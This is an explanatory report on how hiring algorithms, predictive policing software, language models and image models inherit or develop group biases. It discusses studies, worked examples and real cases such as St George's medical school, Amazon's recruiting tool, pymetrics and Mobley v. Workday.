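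One would expect applicants approved by both the recruiters and the algorithm to do better than those on whom they disagreed. The result suggests that the recruiters' approval added little to the algorithm's. When Cowgill asked recruiters to rate the algorithm's picks, their ratings also did not improve on its predictions of who would pass.

The algorithm also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, and people without referrals, elite degrees or previous experience. According to Cowgill, the gains were greatest among applicants recruiters rarely chose but judged inconsistently, as his mathematical model predicts. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result, because the 2020 draft states it in the introduction but has only headings for the sections on differences between applicants and the role of noise. Passing an interview also depended on the judgment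 of the company's engineers, who may have had prejudices too.

The algorithm's weights would have been a misleading guide to whom it helped. An algorithm can penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalise inexperience more. Cowgill reports that a feature's weight and the algorithm's effect on people with that feature often had opposite signs.

### Choosing people in order to learn about them

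Li and colleagues built an algorithm that deliberately selects unusual applicants for interviews, something inconsistent recruiters sometimes do by accident. They used 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. The company rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés. Li and colleagues report that Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but less than 5 percent of those hired.

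They first trained an ordinary supervised model on the people who had interviews in 2016 and 2017, using whether the company hired them as the label. They then simulated letting it choose whom to interview in the following years, and added the outcomes to its training data after every 100 applicants. A second model began with the same predictions but chose people by a different score:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

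The uncertainty is greater for people whose features are rare in the training data. Suppose a typical applicant has a predicted chance of 30 percent and the uncertainty term adds 5 points, while an unusual applicant has a predicted chance of 25 percent and the term adds 15. The supervised model ranks the typical applicant higher, but the exploring model ranks the unusual one higher, by 40 to 35. The result of the interview then enters the training data, which reduces the uncertainty about similar applicants.

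| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Share of those interviewed who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose more women than the recruiters did. A version of the exploring model without columns for race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

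The supervised model was trained on the outcomes of selected people, as in Rambachan and Roth's theorem, yet it more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. This result is consistent with the theorem, which compares the records of a prejudiced employer with those the same employer would have produced with less prejudice. The theorem does not imply that a model will choose more people from a disfavoured group than the recruiters do.

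One of the theorem's conditions also seems not to have been met. The recruiters never met the applicants and saw little information that the model lacked. Because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, Li and colleagues could test whether the recruiters had useful hidden knowledge. If they had, the applicants strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews than those lenient recruiters let through, but they didn't. Label bias could also have played a part, since the label was the company's decision to hire. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' prejudices may have affected that decision.

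The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because nobody knows how the applicants whom recruiters rejected would have done. The researchers inferred this from similar applicants who were interviewed. In addition, the models could learn only from applicants whom both they and the recruiters had chosen. A trial in which the models chose whom to interview would be better evidence.

Exploration can also create a disparity. If Black and Hispanic people were also 13 percent of applicants in the years of the simulation, the exploring model selected other applicants for interviews at about 0.47 times the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants, well below the four-fifths threshold. The supervised model created a larger gap in the other direction, selecting Black and Hispanic applicants at about 0.29 times the rate for everyone else.

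### Decisions that produce the next records

Once a model makes decisions, it affects the records that later models learn from, which can correct some of its mistakes. Suppose the employer in the first example replaces its manager with the model that predicts 3 for women and 2 for men, and hires 100 women without interviews. The new hires average 1.5 and, together with the 25 women already in the records, bring the average for women down to 1.8, below the 2 for men. The employer exposed the model's overestimate by acting on it. If the model had underestimated women instead, the employer would have hired none, and no new record would have revealed the mistake.

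Police departments use predictive software to decide where to send officers, and the crimes officers find there become part of the data for the next prediction. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign et al. (2017) prove with a mathematical model why such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

Suppose district B has twice as much crime as district A, but A happens to have one more crime on record. Each day, a single patrol goes to the district with more recorded crimes and records the crimes it finds there, 3 in A or 6 in B. If nothing else adds to the records, the patrol goes to A every day, and the police never learn about the crime in B.

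Reports from residents help only partly. If residents report 2 crimes a day in A and 4 in B, the record for A still grows faster, by 5 crimes a day compared with 4, because the patrol is there. If they report 4 and 8, the record for B grows faster and the patrol eventually moves there. The records then grow by 14 crimes a day in B and 4 in A, so B appears to have three and a half times as much crime as A instead of twice as much. Ensign and Friedler likewise find that residents' reports can weaken the feedback but cannot remove it. They also show that changing the software's input data can prevent the feedback loop and let the software learn the true crime rates.

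Police searches can reverse bias in one model and create a feedback loop in another because the models use different numbers. Rambachan and Roth's reversal depends on the share of searches that find something, which falls when officers search people with little reason. The patrol in the example follows the total number of crimes found, which rises with every visit. Using the total counts an unpatrolled street as free of crime, just as scoring a rejected applicant 0 counts them as a bad worker.

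### New biases among equal groups

A sequence of decisions can also create a bias that no earlier record contained. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argue that too little exploration can lead people to believe that identical groups differ. Psychologists later tested this with a hiring game, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*.

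The player advises the mayor of an invented city whose residents come from four villages: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one job opening and one applicant from each village. The player picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. The 20 occupations fall into four classes by whether people associate them with high or low competence and high or low warmth. Doctors, for example, rate high on both and janitors low on both. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

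For each village, the researchers measured how unevenly its hires were spread over the four classes of job:

stratification = 2 + Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of the village's hires in each class. The result is 0 if the hires are spread evenly over all four classes, 1 if they are split equally between two, and 2 if they are all in one. The researchers then averaged it over villages and games. Choosing at random gives 0.25 rather than 0, because each village gets only about ten jobs per game and these rarely divide evenly.

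Human players averaged 0.84, while the leading language models of the time averaged 1.39 over 30 games for each model and style of prompt. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to the human players, scoring 0.89 when it reasoned before answering. Newer and larger models usually sorted the villages more strictly than older and smaller ones, although they do better on standard tests that ask about bias one question at a time. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79, more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku.

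Wu and colleagues compared assignments across games to check whether the models' preferences came from training. A model that linked the word "Tufa" with medicine should send the Tufa to medical jobs in every game. Instead, the assignments changed from game to game about as much as they did for human players, so most of the sorting probably came from the results of early hires. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning, however, its assignments varied only about half as much as those of most other models, so some of its sorting may have come from the villages' names or the order in which the prompt listed them.

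The sorting did not lower the models' scores. Every applicant succeeds 90 percent of the time, so any way of choosing earns 36 points on average, and a model that has succeeded with a Tufa doctor has no reason to try a Weki doctor. An employer that looked only at its success rate would not notice a problem, even if one village supplied all the doctors and another all the janitors.

When the researchers lowered the chance of success to 10 percent, the models tried more alternatives and sorted the villages less. GPT-4o without reasoning then did no worse than random choice. But when the researchers set the chances to GPT-4o's own estimates of how many people could do each job, which ranged from 6 to 87 percent, its score rose again to 0.82. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their answers more random, made little difference.

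Adding information about the applicants also reduced stratification, but the effect depended on the kind of information. In a version about finding cities for refugees from four real ethnic groups, adding each person's age and education lowered the stratification score by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.

Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, had mixed results. What worked best was to offer them a second reward for each hire:

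bonus = 1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same village in that class of job)

With this bonus, almost all the models except Gemini sorted the villages less than random choice would. Like the uncertainty term in Li and colleagues' score, the bonus rewards choices that the player has seldom made. This doesn't reduce the number of successful hires in a game where everyone is equally able, but Wu and colleagues point out that it can if the groups' chances of success really differ, for example because one has had less education.

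## What deployed hiring systems have shown

Wu and colleagues knew that every applicant in their game was equally able, and Isley and colleagues knew how far they had distorted their labels. Nobody knows these things about a selection system in real use. Outsiders can sometimes show that such a system puts a group at a disadvantage, but to trace the disadvantage to the training data, they also need to know what the label was and how the results change with different records. Companies seldom reveal this information.

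### St George's Hospital Medical School

By 1979 Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, had written a program to choose which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says the aim was to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until its scores correlated 90 to 95 percent with their gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

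The school's admissions program inferred applicants' race from surname and place of birth, because the application form did not ask about it. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school, describes how he found out. In November 1986 he walked past an office where an administrator was entering an application, and he asked the administrator to enter the applicant as a white man. The program gave a score of 19. When the same applicant was entered as a non-white woman, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the applicant would have been interviewed as a white man but rejected as a non-white woman.

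This was a correspondence experiment with a single application, which is enough to show that a fixed formula used race or sex, but not how much each counted. The administrator did tell Collier, however, that race counted much more than sex.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. According to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), the school accepted that the allegations were proven. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

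There is also good evidence that the bias came from past decisions. Lowry and Macpherson write that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system", and we know its author was trying to match the selectors' gradings. However, the correlation of 0.9 does not prove that the program's penalty was the same size as the selectors'. It leaves about a fifth of the variation in their gradings unexplained, so the program could have been somewhat harsher or more lenient. When Collier confronted him, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse", which could refer to an older version of the program or to the selectors.

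St George's differs from later cases because a person wrote the program's rules. Someone had to decide that the program should infer race from surnames, whereas a modern model can pick up a proxy for race without anyone looking for one.

Student numbers alone would have misleadingly suggested that St George's was fairer than Westminster Medical School. About 12 percent of St George's students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster. But nobody knew the proportion among applicants, so the percentages were weak evidence of how either school treated them. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about race to the application form.

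### Amazon's recruiting tool

Dastin (2018) broke the best-known story about biased hiring software in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from about 50,000 terms in résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

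By 2015 Amazon had realised that its résumé-rating tool was not gender-neutral in rating candidates for technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but the sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

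In the story, Dastin wrote only that Amazon's models looked for patterns in résumés people had submitted, and did not say what the label was. The usual explanation goes further, and it depends on what the label was. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that Amazon trained the tool on "ten years of its own hiring", and classes the case as historical bias. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

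Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and it hires 10 percent of each. A model trained on all 1,000 applicants, with "hired" as the label, finds the same hiring rate for men and women. That gives it no basis for penalising the word "women's", even though nine in ten résumés came from men.

Suppose the developers instead compare the 100 people hired with 100 résumés from the general public, half of them from women. In this table, 90 of the 140 men's résumés (64 percent) belong to people the firm hired, compared with 10 of the 60 women's (17 percent). A model trained on it will rate men much higher, even though the firm treated men and women alike. If the managers had been prejudiced against women, a model trained on either table would penalize women. Whether a mostly male pool of résumés explains Amazon's result therefore depends on how the résumés were labeled.

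One rival explanation is that relevant information was missing from the résumés, as Isley and colleagues suggest. Chance may also have played a part, since 500 models with up to 50,000 terms each could contain many accidental weights. Dastin's sources said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random, so it had probably not learned Amazon's past decisions well either. The reported penalties all disadvantage women, which we would not expect from chance alone, but people describing a bias scandal would naturally remember those examples.

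We also don't know how large the disparity was, because the story gives no selection rates for men and women. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Although the case is good evidence that a model can penalise signs of being a woman, it provides little evidence of why this one did.

### Four million applications screened with games

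*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent study of hiring software in use. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The study shows what a system recommended about real applicants, unlike tests that give language models invented résumés. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

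Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two classes, to distinguish at least 50 people who currently did the job from random profiles in pymetrics's database. In effect, the label recorded whether someone currently did that job for the client.

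If training gives the two classes equal weight and applies no correction for bias, a well-fitted classifier gives a person who plays in a certain way, x, the score

score = E(x) / (E(x) + D(x))

where E(x) is the share of the employees who play that way and D(x) is the share of the database profiles that do. Suppose 30 percent of a bank's analysts play cautiously, compared with 20 percent of the people in the database. A cautious applicant scores 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. If the percentages were the other way round, the score would be 0.4.

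Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, so in this simple version it recommended anyone whose style of play was more common among the employees than in the database. The calculation uses no measure of job performance. Employers could choose which employees served as examples, so a manager's opinion of the staff may have influenced the data. But the examples could not include people the employer had wrongly rejected.

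Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model before using it. Outside researchers, in a study the company funded, found that the seven models they inspected were trained with constraints against adverse impact. The games also leave out the names, universities and hobbies that might openly reveal an applicant's race on a résumé.

On average, the models recommended 58.2 percent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the others as rejected, because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications and people could not have read them all. The assumption is reasonable, but the records do not include whom the employers interviewed or hired. Some clients also divided the scores into more than two grades.

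### Why the overall figures pass the four-fifths test

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

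Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions (10.62 percent) and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.32 percent). Without the correction, the figures would be 17.6 and 8.5 percent.

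An invented example shows how both results can be true. A vendor screens for four employers, each with 100 Black and 100 White applicants.

| Employer | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three, combined | 180 of 300 (60%) | 174 of 300 (58%) | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 30 of 100 (30%) | 58 of 100 (58%) | 0.52 |
| All four | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 232 of 400 (58%) | 0.91 |

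The fourth employer's model recommends Black applicants at about half the rate of White applicants, but combining its results with those of the other three narrows the gap enough for the total to pass.

The real figures follow a similar pattern. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, 25.87 percent of their total, to positions with adverse impact against them. If the models had recommended them for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, they would have received 11,513 more recommendations, or about 29 for every 100 of these applications. That would have raised their overall recommendation rate from 52.5 to about 60 percent, slightly above the rate for White applicants. The gap in these positions is therefore more than enough to account for the overall gap. In the other positions, Black applicants must have been recommended relatively often, or have applied more to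 those where the models recommended most people.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for general readers, gives a different example, a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Some cancelling probably happened in the actual data, but large disparities in opposite directions cannot have been common, because only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against White applicants.

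Bommasani and colleagues are right to prefer the separate figures. American guidelines on discrimination apply to each job, and a Black applicant rejected by a bank doesn't benefit when a warehouse recommends another Black applicant. Averaging by type of occupation also hid most of the problem. These averages fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on 8 and 10 positions respectively. The researchers warn that New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software seems to let a vendor merge data from several employers, which could allow a tool like this one to pass.

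Stanford HAI also says that these tools "increase racial bias". The study does not show that, because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The researchers cite an earlier correspondence study that found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the applicants to pymetrics may have differed in qualifications. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked people suited to the work.

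### The applicants whose race is unknown

Race is missing from the records of about 60 percent of applicants. Applicants could decline to give it, and employers could refuse to let pymetrics ask, so it may be missing for every applicant to some employers. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, that left 772 of the 1,746 positions. The 82 flagged positions are 10.62 percent of those 772 and 4.7 percent of all 1,746.

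Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the total adverse impact, since some affected applicants did not state their race and some affected positions had too few applicants who did. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions affected could be too high or too low. Employers that refused to collect data on race might have had better or worse models than the rest, and applicants who state their race may play the games differently from those who do not.

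### Did the employee data cause the disparity?

The training method makes it plausible that a model would inherit past hiring patterns. If an employer had hired few Black people, its training examples would mostly show how its other employees play, and any difference in how the groups play would count against Black applicants. As in the second Amazon example, this could happen even if the employer had never treated anyone unfairly, because the comparison group came from elsewhere.

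But the study does not isolate the employee data as the cause. The games might measure some traits less accurately for one group, for instance because its members have less practice with similar games. Pymetrics may have corrected its models using data from people who differed from later applicants, so a model could pass the company's checks and still fail them with real applicants. Or the groups may have differed in a trait that the job really requires. Any of these could produce a ratio below 0.8 even if the employee data were perfectly representative.

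The results for sex are slight evidence that the models don't simply copy the existing workforce. Men dominate many technical and financial jobs, so a model that reproduced the characteristics of current employees might be expected to disfavour women in many of them. But adverse impact against women appeared in only 17 positions, or 1.75 percent of those tested. The games may reveal little about sex, or the correction may have worked better for sex than for race.

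To test directly whether the choice of employees lowers the impact ratio, pymetrics could retrain the model for one of the 82 positions on several different sets of employees, including sets with more Black employees who are equally good at the job. It would keep the games and the database profiles fixed and score the same applicants each time. If the impact ratio rose towards 1, the original choice of employees would be a likely cause. If it stayed near its old value, the games or the comparison group would be more likely causes. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, and they say they cannot tell whether a less discriminatory one was available.

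The researchers did find that the models often rejected the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were rejected from all four, compared with about 3 percent if each decision had been independent and made at the average rejection rate. There are simpler explanations for this than different employers' records containing the same bias. The system stored each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect several applications, and 42 models served more than one employer. When the researchers had 495 models score a sample of 939 applicants, at least 52 models recommended each person, but an applicant could still easily pick ten positions whose models scored people similarly.

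### Mobley v. Workday

A major American lawsuit over hiring software has not yet addressed what the software learned. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race.

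The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also allege that Workday uses information about employers' existing workforces to teach its software what a desirable applicant looks like, which may reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide how to sort and reject applicants.

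So far the court has ruled on which claims may go forward. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case proceed on the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its effects. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age, so that other applicants over 40 could be told of the case and join it. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that claims under California law could continue because Workday has its headquarters there.

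On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only if a customer switches them on. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of the people who joined the collective. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

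One of Workday's arguments resembles a controlled comparison. The plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features, and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference that the software caused a given rejection. By the plaintiffs' own figures, employers made about 27 million offers in 2024 in response to more than 356 million applications through Workday, or roughly one for every 13, so most applications fail whatever the software does. But people who join such a case have usually been rejected by every employer they can name, so the comparison can't show whether the features matter. That would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off.

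Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. The expert could not have analysed age, because the data Workday handed over do not include it. As at St George's and pymetrics, missing facts about applicants limit what anyone can prove, but their absence is not evidence that the software is fair.

It therefore remains unproved that Workday's tools put any of these groups at a disadvantage, or that the tools learned to do so from employers' workforces. To win the case, the plaintiffs may not need to prove that any bias came from the training data, because disparate impact concerns the effects of a practice.

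## Group associations learned from text and images

The hiring models described so far learned from a label such as "hired" or "currently does this job". A language model learns from web pages, books and articles in which nobody has marked which passages concern women or how the people in them fared. It can still learn group associations, which are links between a social group and a trait, role or outcome.

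Language models learn by predicting words in text, so those words serve as the labels. Suppose 100 sentences in the training text begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 90 of them and "he" in 10. A well-fitted model will give "she" a probability of 90 percent, just as the hiring model gave identical applicants the firm's past hiring rate.

To make such predictions, a model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers like the document embeddings in the admissions experiment. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings. If "Emily" and "secretary" both often occur near "she", their vectors become more alike even if the two words never appear in the same sentence. Image models can pick up associations in a similar way. CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, learn to give each picture a vector similar to that of its caption.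 If captions containing "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, the vector for "nurse" ends up closer to the vectors for pictures of women than to those for pictures of men.

### The word-embedding association test

Since 1998, psychologists have used the Implicit Association Test to measure people's associations by timing how quickly they pair words. Most people pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with pleasant words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built an equivalent test for word embeddings, which are ready-made collections of word vectors. They replaced reaction times with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

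The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as technical jobs and caring jobs, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for men and words for women. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = (average similarity of w to the words in A) − (average similarity of w to the words in B)

The effect size compares the two sets of target words:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

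Here is an invented example with two words in each target set.

| Target word | Similarity to words for men | Similarity to words for women | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (X) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| programmer (X) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| librarian (Y) | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| nurse (Y) | 0.28 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

The average of s is 0.08 in X and −0.08 in Y, and the standard deviation over the four words is about 0.0825. The effect size is therefore 0.16 / 0.0825, or 1.94. The largest possible value is 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. To check whether chance could produce such a result, the test regroups the target words into two equal sets in other ways and counts how often the difference is larger. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 possible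 groupings.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a widely used word embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, and found every human stereotype they looked for. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (effect size 1.50), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). Men's names were closer to words about careers, and women's names were closer to words about family (1.81).

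They also tested names from a correspondence experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which American employers were 50 percent more likely to offer interviews to applicants with white-sounding names. The white-sounding names were again closer to pleasant words. This result fits the idea that recruiters absorb such associations from language, but it would also occur if recruiters and the people who write web pages had learned the same prejudice somewhere else.

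The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, not how far apart they are. Dividing every s in the table by ten would leave it at 1.94. So would adding 0.2 to every s, although "nurse" would then be closer to words for men than to words for women. The effect sizes also cannot be compared with those from human tests, because the "subjects" are words, not people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) warns that the test systematically overestimates bias, citing a 2019 proof. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes transforming the vectors before the test to correct for their tendency to cluster in a few directions.

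### Do the associations mirror the world?

Some associations in the GloVe vectors closely match the facts. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with women and the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. In their 2016 draft, they wrote that "bias is the regularities discovered", and that any method of finding patterns in data should be expected to produce it. They reserved the word "prejudice" for biases that do harm, and argued that no algorithm could identify these without knowledge of the society concerned.

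However, a model's associations can correlate highly with the real figures and still get the size of the differences wrong. Suppose women make up 30, 50 and 70 percent of the workers in three occupations, but the model's associations match figures of 10, 50 and 90 percent. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model doubles the first and third occupations' distance from an even split.

Other associations do not match the facts. About half of all people are women, so if text mirrored the population, "person" would be as close to words for women as to words for men. *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN* (2022) tested this on more than 630 billion English words and found that "person" and "people" were closer to words for men. The text might still accurately record whom people write about, if they write more about men.

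Age is a useful test case because it can be checked against official records. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Many came from searches for 3,495 English words for social roles, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". They hired 6,392 people to judge the gender and age of the faces, with three people judging each face. In every source, the women looked younger than the men.

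The gap also appeared where the researchers knew people's true ages, so bias among the judges is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones in pictures from IMDb, a film and television database, and 3.3 years younger in pictures from Wikipedia. These pictures are accurate records of an industry that may favour young women, but they are a misleading guide to what women in general look like.

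Guilbeault and colleagues then compared Google's pictures of occupations with US census data, which show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. In sales, services and production, the women were older than the men in every year the researchers examined, but in Google's pictures the men were older.

The comparison is limited because the researchers had the ages of men and women only for five broad industries, not for each occupation. If women entered surgery recently, for example, female surgeons may really be younger than male surgeons, even if women in the wider industry are older on average. The census figures therefore show distortion in the overall pattern, but not necessarily in every image search.

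The language models showed the same pattern. The researchers studied nine, with training data collected between 2013 and 2023. For each of the 3,495 words, they measured whether it was closer to language about men or women, and to language about old or young people. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the correlation between "male" and "old" was 0.87. Over the past decade, the share of women in an American occupation has been unrelated to its median age, so text that mirrored the workforce should show little or no correlation among occupations.

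One of the words they used to define old age in the simpler models was "senior", which also means high-ranking, so part of the association could be between men and rank. They got the same result with a longer list that included "elderly" and "retired", so rank is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In June 2024 they also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most were for applicants with one of 16 female or 16 male names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupation, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When the researchers asked ChatGPT only to include the applicant's gender and let it choose the name, the age gap was 1.3 years, so the particular names were not the main cause.

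The same model then scored the résumés out of 100 and gave the highest scores to older men, although ten extra years of age raised a man's score only about 0.4 points more than a woman's. Among young applicants, it scored women higher than men. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o mini further to shape how it answers (post-training), so the age gap may not come from web text alone.

Distorted pictures can also affect people, who then write more text. In an experiment with 459 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to search Google for pictures of occupations and others, the control group, to search for unrelated things such as apples. Compared with the control group, participants who had picked an image of a woman guessed that people in that occupation were 1.75 years younger, and those who had picked an image of a man guessed that they were 0.64 years older. Participants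 chose the pictures themselves, however, so some may have picked an image that matched what they already believed.

### How much of a model's bias its data explain

Distortion in both a model and its training data does not prove that one caused the other. To compare the two word by word, researchers need to know who appears in the training data, which large web collections seldom record. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, added this information to a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures that developers had used to train several public versions of CLIP. About 9 percent of the pictures were no longer online.

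A detection program drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes too small to judge, which left almost 200 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. They used three existing models to label a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They then selected 100,000 of these, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used them to train a classifier that labelled the rest.

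Two people checked the classifier on 648 images and found no case where it confused a man with a woman. It sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. All these labels are based on how people look, which may differ from how they would describe themselves.

About 42 percent of the labeled boxes showed men and 35 percent showed women. In pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, men appeared 57 percent more often than in the collection as a whole, people who looked Black 51 percent more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern about three times as often.

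To measure data bias for a word such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues took every picture with that word in its caption that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They did this for more than 2,000 words for social roles, each of which appeared at least 100 times. For CLIP, they measured model bias with a relative of the word-embedding association test:

model bias = (average similarity of the word to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / (standard deviation of the similarities)

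They also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from descriptions. For each word on the list, they used a prompt like "a picture of a sailor" to collect up to 100 usable pictures, then counted how many showed women.

The researchers fitted a straight line that predicts model bias from data bias, and reported how much of the variation between words it explains:

R² = 1 − (variation left over around the line) / (total variation in model bias)

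For the main CLIP model, R² was 0.71 when its bias was measured with pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other collections. For Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. So when a word appeared in the captions of more pictures of women, the models usually associated that word with women.

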